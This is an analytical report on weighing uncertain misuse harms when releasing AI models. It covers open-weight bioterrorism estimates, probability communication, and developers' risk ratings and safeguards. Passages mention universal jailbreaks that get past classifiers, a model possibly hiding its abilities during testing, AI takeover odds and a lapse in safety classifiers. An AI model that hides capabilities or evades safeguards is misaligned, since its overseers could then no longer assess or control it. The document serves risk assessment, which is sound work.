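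The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised robust satisficing because it works outwards from the best estimate, which may be nowhere near the truth when uncertainty is severe. In the example, though, readers can easily compare the robustness figure with the interval. Guarded release at *e* = 10% earns its $50 billion until the harm reaches seven times the median, but the interval goes up to ten times, so the protection does not cover the top of the interval.

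Robust decision making depends on which futures the analysts include, and it doesn't always identify a best option. Its defenders would say that isn't its main purpose. An analyst who finds that guarded release fails only when *e* times the harm exceeds $120 billion knows what to monitor after the release, and can design a release that the developer will cut back if *e* times the harm gets too high.

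### When a release can't be undone

That kind of design works only if the developer can cut back the release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in the Centre for Future Generations' report that nobody can recall an open model. With a closed model, a company can screen requests and shut down accounts, as *Media Monitor* (2026) notes in its summary of an MIT Technology Review article on the dispute. Governments also lose much of their control once the weights are released. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

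The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that an irreversible decision has an added disadvantage when better information may arrive later, because the decision-maker gives up the chance to use it. The payoff table leaves this out because it treats a release as a single choice.

In the example, this cost depends on what the developer can learn. Suppose it learns after a year which of the three harm levels is correct. A standard approximation weights the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles at 18.5%, 63% and 18.5%, which makes the mean harm $250 billion, close to the $266 billion above. If safeguards let through half the harm, the average net benefits are as follows.

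| $ billion a year, *e* = 50%, invented except for the harm interval | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold permanently | 0 | 0 |
| Open release | −100 | −100 |
| Guarded release, never changed | −5 | −5 |
| Guarded release for a year, then the best option | −5 | +70 |

In the last row, the developer opens the weights if the harm turns out to be low, keeps the guarded release if it is at the median, and withdraws the model if it is high. So a guarded release is well worth making as a first stage, even if it fails as a permanent choice when judged by the mean. The developer learns the same thing after an open release but can't act on it. With good safeguards (*e* = 10%), staging matters much less, raising the average only from $95 billion to $99 billion.

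A developer that uses an upper-bound rule couldn't accept even the first year, because the worst case is a loss of $380 billion. It could start smaller. If access for vetted users were worth $20 billion and let through 1% of the harm, the net benefit would be $10 billion even at the top of the interval. (Vetting has to be strict for this to work. In the cyber calculation, exposure had to stay below 1.5% of that from a public interface.)

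Assuming that a year is enough to learn the true harm is optimistic, especially in biology. At the top of Righetti's range, the chance of a lone-actor epidemic is 12.75% a year, so about seven years in eight would pass without one even if the worst estimate were correct. A first stage without an epidemic is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low. The first stage can still show how many users try to get past the safeguards and how many succeed, which is evidence about *e*. Cyberattacks are frequent, so a staged release provides more evidence about them.

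Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, staged the release of its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company decided to do safety testing before publishing the weights because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that at first only selected security partners had access, in controlled environments. By late September, Anthropic was warning that anyone could download and modify the model. The first stage therefore lasted weeks, which gives defenders a head start but can't show much about how criminals will use the model.

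Competition limits how long a stage can usefully last. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the best open-weight model of June 2026 on hacking tasks and found it 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models from the first nine months of 2025. If a rival is about to publish equally capable weights, a developer that waits a year prevents only a few months of harm. An open release is also a little less final than it looks, because its marginal harm shrinks when others publish something equivalent.

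A sensible policy would match the rule to the release stage. The mean is a reasonable guide for a stage that the developer can reverse, as long as the developer really would withdraw the model. Publishing the weights should also require passing an upper-bound rule or a strict cap, because the developer could not undo a mistake.

### The argument over 100,000 deaths a year

The best-known public argument about the irreversible stage began in June 2025, soon after Anthropic announced that it couldn't rule out that its Opus 4 model would significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt estimated that open-weight models with this ability would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world in which nobody releases such weights and closed models have good safeguards.

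The estimate comes mostly from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt puts at about 30 million deaths. Open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1 percentage points would add 30,000 deaths a year, so the other 70,000 must come from the "somewhat more" and from worse events. For example, Greenblatt mentions that an early, widely reported attack could inspire imitators, as mass shootings do. Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain and gives no interval.

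The figure is about eight times Righetti's 12,000 extra deaths, mostly because it is a mean and Righetti's number is a median. The lognormal fit to Righetti's ranges gives a mean of about 50,000 extra deaths, counting only lone attackers. The two means are therefore within a factor of about two, which is very close for this subject.

At $1–10 million per death, Greenblatt values the harm at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. To match the harm, open weights would have to add 0.1% to 1% to world output, compared with releasing the same models in closed form. At Righetti's value of $8.75 million per death, the harm is $875 billion a year. If that figure replaced the mean in the example, guarded release would need safeguards that let through less than 14%.

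Even so, Greenblatt concluded that the benefits of open release at this level of ability probably outweigh the deaths, because open models would reduce the risk that AI systems eventually take control from humans. They would let outside researchers study and modify capable systems freely, and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt put the chance of takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Greenblatt declined to campaign for open release, which would mean "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, but also thought that people worried about takeover shouldn't campaign against it.

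The post doesn't work through the numbers, but twenty percent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so a year of open release prevents more deaths than it causes if it reduces those expected deaths by more than one part in 16,000. That is a small change, but an equally small increase in the risk of takeover would double the total deaths expected from open release. This is the problem of the extreme tail again, this time on the benefit side, and nobody has measured even the direction of the effect.

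Commenters on the post attacked both sides of the balance:

- One argued that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and mostly worked with small ones. Developers could then publish small models, get most of the research benefit and keep the large ones closed. Greenblatt accepted that the benefit was quite uncertain but expected researchers to move to bigger models.
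- Another pointed out that terrorists already have many cheap ways to do enormous damage and don't use them. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but argued that a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough for probabilities this low.
- A third thought that 0.1% was too low.
- Others thought the post missed costs, such as helping states that can't build a frontier model themselves, or releasing a dangerous model that had hidden its abilities during testing.

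Two months later, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, Greenblatt estimated that the release would kill about 2,000 people in expectation and tentatively supported it. The 2,000 is the marginal harm of one model when similar open models already exist, so the fiftyfold difference from the earlier estimate doesn't reflect an equal change in Greenblatt's view of the danger. Greenblatt writes that the figure would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer.

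The model's own risk was also uncertain. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that it would meet OpenAI's High threshold for biology, and a 40% chance that filtering its training data had made a big difference, although its scores on biology tests showed no obvious drop. One commenter put the risk at close to zero because the model did much worse on unfamiliar tests than on standard ones. Another, who had laboratory experience, argued that written tests can't measure manual skills such as handling a pipette without contaminating a sample, so nobody knew how much risk the models posed. The Active Site trial supports the second objection, since AI gave novices no measurable advantage. But it was too small to rule out a modest uplift, and newer models are much more capable.

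Greenblatt's conclusion applied only to models that help amateurs with known weapons. In the 2025 post, Greenblatt argues that open weights would probably be harmful once models can make AI research progress about 1.5 times faster or can copy themselves and survive without human help. Greenblatt also argues that the biological risk would grow sharply once models can speed up the design of new weapons.

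By 2026, the argument had moved from individual releases to whether governments should restrict open weights at all. More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, signed a letter in favour of open models. The blogger Scott Alexander takes a neutral position in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. His decision rule is, in effect, to act in advance only on dangers that will give no warning. He argues that a hostile superintelligence would hide until it was ready, so people have to prepare for it early. In his view, criminal misuse would give warning, because AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He expects governments to ban open models after the first AI-assisted attack that kills even two people, and thinks campaigning for a ban before then would use up political goodwill and fail.

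Alexander acknowledges the strongest objection, that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that there may be no attack in the interval between "twice" and "a thousand times". His reply is that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone will be enough to alarm governments. Hacking may well alarm them, but the ban would come too late for any model that people had already downloaded. Waiting for a warning is therefore much safer if the models published before it are only slightly dangerous, but the estimates of biological harm are too wide for a developer to know whether that is still true of its next model.

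## Writing the estimate down for someone who must decide

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs about a 30% chance of success. In writing, they told President Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean good odds, but the officer who wrote it had meant "not too good". Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* to show the harm vague wording can do. The leaders of an AI company are in a similar position when they decide on a release using someone else's estimate, and a phrase such as "moderate risk" leaves them to guess what the estimator meant.

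### A checklist and a specimen

A person who has to decide needs eight things, preferably on one page:

1. the decision and its options, including not releasing the model;
2. the criterion in full, with the harm it counts, the period, the baseline and the summary figure to compare with it;
3. the median and the mean, each under its own name;
4. the 90% interval, next to those two figures;
5. the chance of exceeding the criterion, with and without the model;
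6. the switching values, next to the values that the estimator used;
7. whose judgement the estimate is, and who disagrees;
8. what the estimate leaves out, including any evidence that the writer held back.

The example below uses Righetti's bioterrorism figures. The limit of 10,000 deaths a year, the developer and its options are invented. The means and the chances of exceeding the limit come from lognormal curves fitted to Righetti's percentiles. Each mean is given as a range because different fits produce different means.

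> The options are to release the model through a public interface now, release it after adding safeguards, restrict it to vetted users, or withhold it. The limit is a mean of 10,000 deaths a year from epidemics that lone attackers cause, including deaths that would happen without the model. Releasing the model now would exceed the limit, and releasing it with safeguards would meet it only if they stopped 96–99% of the added harm, which nobody has tested. If the model can coach people through laboratory work and planning, the estimate is a mean of 60,000–80,000 deaths a year, with a median of 14,000 and a 90% interval of 1,200–305,000. Without the model, the mean is 8,000–9,000, the median 2,000 and the 90% interval 146–35,000. The chance that the long-run average is above the limit is about 60% with the model and 18% without it. The finding would change if the average epidemic killed fewer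 than 300,000–430,000 people (the estimate is 2.5 million), or if the mean yearly chance of an epidemic were below 0.4% (the estimate is about 3%). These estimates are Righetti's judgement; eleven reviewers gave a median of 8,000 and an interval of 550–250,000. Confidence is low because there is little evidence on how many people would attempt an attack, and none from past attacks of this kind. The estimates leave out states, groups of more than five, agents that don't spread between people, illness, economic damage, and the chance that the model lacks the capability.

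The finding comes near the top because some readers will stop there. It would be very different if the limit applied to the median. The median toll without the model is 2,000, which leaves room under the limit for 8,000 of the 12,000 added deaths, so the safeguards would have to stop only a third of them. Someone who read "expected deaths: 14,000" without knowing it was a median could easily approve safeguards that were far too weak.

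The last item on the "left out" line matters less than it seems. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that the model has the capability, the mean toll falls to roughly 33,000–45,000, still well above the limit. The mean would meet the limit only if the developer were 96–99% sure that the model lacked the capability.

The "whose judgement" line can't cover everything about the reviewers. Righetti sent them a draft with the reasoning behind the estimates and advised them to spend about five hours on their own. The draft gave them more to work with, but Righetti acknowledges that it could have anchored them to the numbers in it. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than 11 independent estimates would be. Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey didn't see Righetti's numbers, but their question covered all human-caused epidemics, not just those started by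 lone attackers.

Some evidence also has to stay out of a public report. Righetti gives less detail about the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic than about the other inputs, because the details are sensitive. He offers more to some decision-makers on request. A public report should say which input has details withheld, since outsiders can't check that part.

### Probability words

The usual alternative to a number is a word with an official meaning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines "very likely" as above 90%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "exceptionally unlikely" as below 1%.

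Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the words in this way. They asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought the authors meant, and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the sentences, and 3% of them gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%. In a second group, which could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, 6% did. Two further groups saw a numerical range next to each word.

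A later study tested the last format on almost 11,000 people in 17 languages. According to Budescu (2016), *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, readers in every sample took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words raised the share of people who understood the phrases as intended from 27% to 40% (FERN, *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*).

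Part of the problem is that the official definitions don't match ordinary usage. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from the meanings people already give to probability words. Readers understood these better than the scales used by the IPCC and by US and British intelligence. In the climate data, about 40% of interpretations were consistent with the new scale, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

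Even a well-designed scale of probability words works poorly for misuse risk, because most of the probabilities are tiny. On one scale that US intelligence analysts have used, everything up to 14% is "remote", so the word would be the same before and after Righetti's sevenfold increase in the yearly chance of an epidemic, from 0.15% to 1.05%. The current US scale uses "remote" for 1–5% and has no word for anything lower.

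Friedman and colleagues measured how much information is lost by using such scales. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made about world events between 2011 and 2015, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They rounded each forecast to the middle of its category and scored it again. The score was the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. "Superforecasters" were the top 2% of performers.

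| Categories | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, current US intelligence scale | 0.7% | 6% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three, such as low, moderate and high confidence | 12% | 236% |
| Two, such as "we judge that it will" or "won't" | 31% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their original errors were small and a few questions push the averages up. On the median question, using three categories increased their error by 55%. Using so few categories still clearly increases error, and the best forecasters' error increases the most.

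For misuse risk, the lowest category matters most. Among forecasts below 14%, rounding to seven equal categories increased the superforecasters' error by 86% on average. For all forecasters, the average increase was 3%, and the error on the median question fell slightly. So fine distinctions between small probabilities are informative when they come from very good forecasters, and perhaps tell us very little otherwise. Nobody knows whether the biosecurity experts are that good. The researchers could score the forecasts in the study because the events were settled an average of 76 days later, but an epidemic with a 1% yearly chance may not occur for decades.

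### Stating confidence separately

Intelligence reports often state a level of confidence as well as, or instead of, a probability, but the two are different. Most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Writers confuse the two, and Friedman and colleagues point to the 2017 US intelligence report on Russian interference in the presidential election as an example. Its key judgements have labels such as "high confidence" and "moderate confidence" but none of the report's own probability words, so readers can't tell how likely the judgements are to be true.

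Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue for keeping probability and confidence separate, and note that analysts often struggle to define confidence. Confusing the two is a particular danger with misuse estimates. If a developer writes that it has "low confidence that the model poses a serious risk", a reader may conclude that the model is probably safe, when the developer may have meant that the evidence is poor.

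The specimen avoids this by giving the probability as a number and using the confidence line to describe the evidence. The interval already shows how unsure Righetti is, and the confidence line explains why, so the reader can judge whether more research is likely to help.

### What ranges and numbers do to readers

Many officials worry that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first experiment, people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some texts gave only a central figure, some added a numerical range, and others added a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or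 lower.

Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and the verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. The verbal warning also lowered trust in the source by 0.21, while the range hardly lowered it at all. On the BBC site, a range around the unemployment rate had no significant effect on trust in either the number or the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) describes a growing body of research with similar results.

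The third experiment had the widest range: unemployment fell by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Readers trusted the number about as much when the text gave the central figure and the range together as when it gave no range. Their trust fell by a little over a third of a standard deviation when the text gave the range alone or wrote the uncertainty as plus or minus 99,000. This is a reason to print the median beside the interval, as the specimen does.

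The second experiment is more worrying, because halving or doubling the width of the range didn't significantly change how uncertain readers thought the number was. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that people couldn't tell whether a range was wide or narrow without more context. Those ranges were all narrow, at most about 20% of the central figure, and even the widest in the third experiment is only thirteenfold. A 250-fold range may be wide enough for anyone to notice, but these experiments can't show that. Steady trust isn't entirely good news here either, because someone who trusts the figure of 14,000 as much after seeing the range as before hasn't understood the range. So a report should also put the width into words, for example "the true figure could be ten times lower or twenty times higher".

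Giving chances as numbers instead of words also affects what people decide. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017), 407 national security officials and 1,458 online participants read about possible operations, such as a hostage rescue. Half saw the chances as words ("likely") and half as percentages ("65 percent"). All of them rated their support for acting, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

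- Among the online participants, support for acting was 0.45 points lower with numbers.
- In one sample of 199 officials, it was 0.8 points lower, and support for waiting was almost a full point higher.
- In the other sample of 208 officials, support for acting was only 0.1 points lower, which could easily be chance.

The numbers didn't make any of the samples more willing to act, which is evidence against the fear that percentages make officials reckless. However, the researchers couldn't tell whether the numbers made people think harder about the risks or just made them uneasy. The vignettes also gave single percentages, mostly between 35% and 80%, so the results are limited evidence of how officials would respond to a range from 0.15% to 12.75%.

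In a second experiment in the same paper, participants estimated the chances that various statements about world affairs were true, using either percentages or seven probability words. Officials who used percentages had errors 14% larger than those who used words, and for online participants the difference was 11%, mainly because people using numbers gave more extreme answers. The effect was concentrated among the worst estimators and wasn't significant in the more accurate half. So numbers seem safer for readers than for untrained estimators.

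Training can help with this. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved performance. A developer that collects estimates from experts could give them far more than two minutes. A report that names whose judgement an estimate rests on should also mention whether those experts had any practice at this.

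### Charts, rounding and pooled intervals

On an ordinary axis running up to 305,000 deaths, Righetti's median is less than 5% of the way up, and the bottom of the interval looks the same as zero. Analysts therefore usually draw such estimates on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same amount. Halstead and Righetti do this for damage from computer worms, with a bar for the 90% interval and a line for the median.

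A logarithmic axis causes three problems of its own:

- The median of 14,000 appears near the middle of the bar, so the upper half looks about as important as the lower half. In fact the lower half covers about 13,000 deaths and the upper half 291,000. A separate mark for the mean, about three-quarters of the way up, helps to correct this impression.
- The axis has no zero, so the chart can't show the possibility that a model adds no harm at all.
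- The bars with and without the AI overlap over most of their length, and readers may conclude that the AI makes no clear difference. But much of the width comes from unknowns that the two scenarios share, which cancel out when one compares them.

An *exceedance curve* shows the chance that harm exceeds each possible level. It suits readers who have a limit in mind, because they can look up the chance of exceeding it. A few points from the curve are often enough. The points here come from lognormal curves fitted separately to the upper and lower halves of Righetti's intervals.

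| Long-run average deaths a year above | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 59% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 15% |
| 1 million | Under 0.1% | 1% |

This exceedance curve shows how unsure the estimator is about the long-run average. Another kind looks similar but shows how often a bad year happens. Righetti's estimate of the chance that an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths starts in a given year is 1.05%, while the chance that the long-run average is above 10,000 deaths a year is 59%. Either figure could be described as "the chance of more than 10,000 deaths a year", so a report has to specify which one is given.

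It's better to compare the unrounded figures and then round to two significant digits. Some writers round estimates this uncertain to the nearest power of ten, but that can change the comparison. Righetti's 14,000 and the reviewers' 8,000 are on opposite sides of the invented limit of 10,000, and both become 10,000. The baseline of 2,000 becomes 1,000, so a sevenfold increase turns into a tenfold one. If the finding depends on the difference between 14,000 and 10,000, the report should say that the estimate can't support it, and give the 59% instead.

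Pooled intervals can also mislead by hiding disagreement. Righetti's summary chart uses the same kind of box for the author's own uncertainty and for the reviewers' pooled medians. When forecasters estimated the chance that a known virus design could start an epidemic, their answers fell into two clusters, with both the experts and the superforecasters split. A median that falls between two clusters matches hardly anyone's estimate. Righetti gave that survey question little weight, partly because some participants had misunderstood it. Righetti's more detailed charts add a thin bar for each respondent, and anyone who reports a pooled interval should do the same.

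### The argument about false precision

The main objection to giving numbers is that they make guesswork look like science. Mark Lowenthal warns in a standard textbook on intelligence that a numerical probability conveys "a degree of precision that does not exist". In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to use percentages to express likelihood. Misuse estimates seem easy to criticise on these grounds. Righetti's 14,000, for example, is a product of judgements about events that have never happened.

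The economist Charles Manski, who recommended minimax regret to planners, has long criticised the opposite fault, which he calls "incredible certitude". His examples include the US Congressional Budget Office's single-figure forecasts of a bill's cost over ten years. He wants analysts to publish the interval that their data and assumptions support, even if it is too wide to settle the question.

The two complaints are mostly compatible. Both are about a single figure that looks more certain than it is, which happens with misuse estimates. The abstract of Righetti's report gives "12,000 additional expected deaths per year, or ~$100B" without an interval, although the intervals appear in the summary two pages later. Readers are most likely to quote the abstract, so the range belongs there too.

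The critics disagree about what to do next. Using words instead of numbers avoids false precision, but the judgement remains and is hard to check. Suppose the developer in the specimen writes that the risk from releasing the model now is "acceptably low". Given the limit and Righetti's 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is true only if the mean yearly chance of an epidemic is below 0.4%. The developer has made a claim about the probability even if it doesn't print a number, and outsiders could challenge "below 0.4%" more easily than "acceptably low".

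Halstead and Righetti think an explicit estimate, even a deeply uncertain one, is better than intuition alone. They call their figures "order-of-magnitude guides" and give wide intervals. Barbara Mellers, a co-author of the 2018 forecasting study, told the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision "can be real", but that using broad categories discards the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters.

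The evidence so far favors publishing the numbers. Ranges reduced readers' trust only slightly, percentages made readers a little more cautious if anything, and words lost information and misled most readers. The main evidence against publishing is that giving numbers makes weak estimators overconfident, which is a reason to train estimators and choose them carefully. But none of the experiments described here used an estimate of AI risk or a range anywhere near as wide as Righetti's, which is a large gap.

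An estimator who can't give an interval they would defend, for instance because a capability is completely new, can still publish a switching value, the probability at which the decision would change. For example, they can write, "This release meets our limit only if the yearly chance of an epidemic is below 0.4%." That figure is calculated from the limit and the assumed size of an epidemic, so it can be precise even when the estimator doesn't know the actual probability. The person who decides then has to say whether they believe the chance is below 0.4%.

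## How AI developers have decided and reported

AI developers have mostly decided on releases without a figure for the harm that a model might do. Anthropic set the pattern when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company applied its "ASL-3" protections, stricter safeguards that include *classifiers* (separate AI systems that scan conversations and block dangerous ones) and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic calls this a "precautionary decision", made because the model's improving test results meant the company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could help amateurs make biological weapons, though it hadn't concluded that the model could.

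### "We can't rule it out"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives the figures from one of those tests. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25%, while those who had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points.

That is 2.53 times the control group's score, and Anthropic had set its threshold for ASL-3 at 2.8 times, or 70%. Judged by the average, Opus 4 was under the threshold, but 70% lies inside the range from 50% to 76%. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, scored 42%, plus or minus 11, so even the top of its range was far below 70%, and Anthropic left it under the lighter ASL-2 protections. (This treats the control group's 25% as exact, which it surely isn't.)

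An upper-bound rule would have led to both decisions, although other tests and expert testers' opinions also contributed. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the 2.53 figure as enough to trigger ASL-3, but that is true only for a developer that looks at the top of the range. Anthropic also does not apply the rule mechanically. Claude Haiku 4.5 has ASL-2 protections, although it scored 0.76 on a virology task, just below the threshold of 0.8.

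OpenAI adopted much the same rule. In August 2025 it treated GPT-5 as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. It later treated GPT-5.5 as High too. *AI and biological risk*, another forum post, notes that OpenAI's High level is close to Anthropic's lower weapons threshold.

More testing hasn't settled whether Anthropic's best models meet the threshold. Nine months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that they "potentially do meet" it, but that it was highly uncertain about this. In the system card for Opus 4.7, the safety document released with the model, Anthropic still found it hard to be confident either way.

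### What the rule commits a developer to

A developer that can't tell whether a model is dangerous should add safeguards if they are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. So "can't rule it out" seems right as a rule about capability, but it commits the developer to a much weaker claim about risk.

The harm that remains after a model crosses the threshold depends on how good the safeguards have to be. Anthropic's standard calls for a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Righetti estimates that AI help might raise the yearly chance of a lone-actor epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%. Safeguards that stopped 90% of that increase would leave the chance at about 0.24%, or 1.6 times the baseline. The standard doesn't define "significantly" with a number, so it is unclear whether the remaining increase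 would count as significant.

The rule also removes a developer's reason to measure how much its most capable models help people. Since Opus 4, Anthropic has reserved its expensive trials with human participants for models below the frontier, where the result could change the protections. The February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 therefore cites the trial of Opus 4 instead of a new one. This is sensible for the release decision, which a new trial wouldn't change. But anyone estimating harm needs that measurement for the current model, and nobody has run the trial.

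The rule of acting on what can't be ruled out constrains a company only as long as the threshold doesn't change. Anthropic has a higher threshold for *novel* weapons, which attackers design to be worse than anything known. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" capable teams make them. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised it "to better track the threat model of concern". It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, a company following the rule would have had to treat the threshold as crossed.

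There is a decent argument for the change. Anthropic had written in February that classifiers broad enough to cover novel weapons could hold back useful biology, and that it wasn't clear whether society would gain from them. But a developer that weighs the benefits against the harms by rewording a threshold hides that judgement from most readers. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, no longer takes thresholds literally. He expects developers to find a way round a threshold that a model crosses harmlessly, and to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold covers it.

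Anthropic released Fable 5 with broad biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and that requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design go to a different model, Opus 5.

Cybersecurity is a clearer case, because Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold and its Risk Reports give no cyber rating. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that cyber risk nevertheless drove the company's most cautious release. Tests showed a large advance in offensive skill, so Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to invited partners who secure critical software and gave the public Fable 5, which has the same weights and broader classifiers. Anthropic could decide this without a harm estimate, because it could be fairly sure that vetted access was safer than public access.

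### Worst-case tests before an irreversible release

Access controls don't work for a model with downloadable weights. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it released GPT-5, and it couldn't treat the open model as High and put safeguards around it. Instead, its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. For biology, they used tasks related to creating threats and gave the model a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions.

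The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both fields. It might be slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it didn't advance the frontier much. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for publishing the weights.

This is the closest any of these developers has come to using an upper bound to decide on an irreversible step, and it is better than guessing. But the bound reflects what one skilled team achieved in the summer of 2025, and people can still download the weights and retrain them with newer methods. The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it sounds, because o3 had already matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI assessed capability but did not estimate deaths from the release. The only such estimate, about 2,000, came from Greenblatt, who was outside the company.

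Google's reports, including the October 2026 one on Gemini 4 Argon, are even further from a harm estimate, because they compare test results with capability levels. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the early-warning threshold for weapons uplift, and Google added safeguards. The tests are mostly benchmarks, which made up around 80% of Google DeepMind's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's when Epoch AI counted them for *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Epoch AI adds that readers can at least interpret benchmark results, but developers disclose too little about their other tests for readers to interpret those.

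### What Anthropic's ratings contain

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the most serious attempt by a developer to assess the risk its models pose, not just their capabilities. They cover all of the company's models, including those used only internally, and the safeguards on them. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 announcement that the reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

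| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 | Figures for likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible | None |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty | None in February; 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade in August |
| AI sabotage or misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Low | None |
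| Automated research and development | Very low | Low | None |

The reports appear every three to six months, whatever the release schedule, and don't decide releases. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic considers it an advantage that they don't block anything, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Conclusions about individual models are often comparative. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This carries over the earlier model's rating, including any mistake in it.

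#### Known weapons

Anthropic's February report claims that AI could "materially increase the likelihood" of chemical or biological attacks. It cites Righetti's study in a footnote to support this, but repeats none of the study's numerical estimates. For the scale of harm, the report quotes several published estimates of losses from COVID-19, such as $28 trillion of lost output over six years and 7–13 million excess deaths.

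The nearest thing to a probability is Anthropic's 2025 prediction that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks (tricks that get past the safeguards on almost any question) would exist on at most one day in every five to ten. If harm rose in proportion to those days, the safeguards would let through 10–20% of it. Lognormal fits to Righetti's ranges give a mean of about 50,000 added deaths a year without safeguards, so 5,000–10,000 a year would remain.

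Anthropic has good reasons to expect far fewer deaths. An amateur would need weeks or months of help, most jailbreaks seem to make the model's answers worse, and the company had found no public universal jailbreak since May 2025. Still, "very low but not negligible" could describe five deaths a year or 5,000, and readers can't tell which.

Anthropic also applied the phrase to both its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that from other developers' systems, and the absolute risk, which is the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Separating the two improves on most company policies. But they are unlikely to be equal, so a phrase that fits both must cover a wide range.

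#### The gap in the safeguards

In August, Anthropic disclosed that the biology classifiers had never run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the classifiers and the logging of flagged conversations, so nobody noticed.

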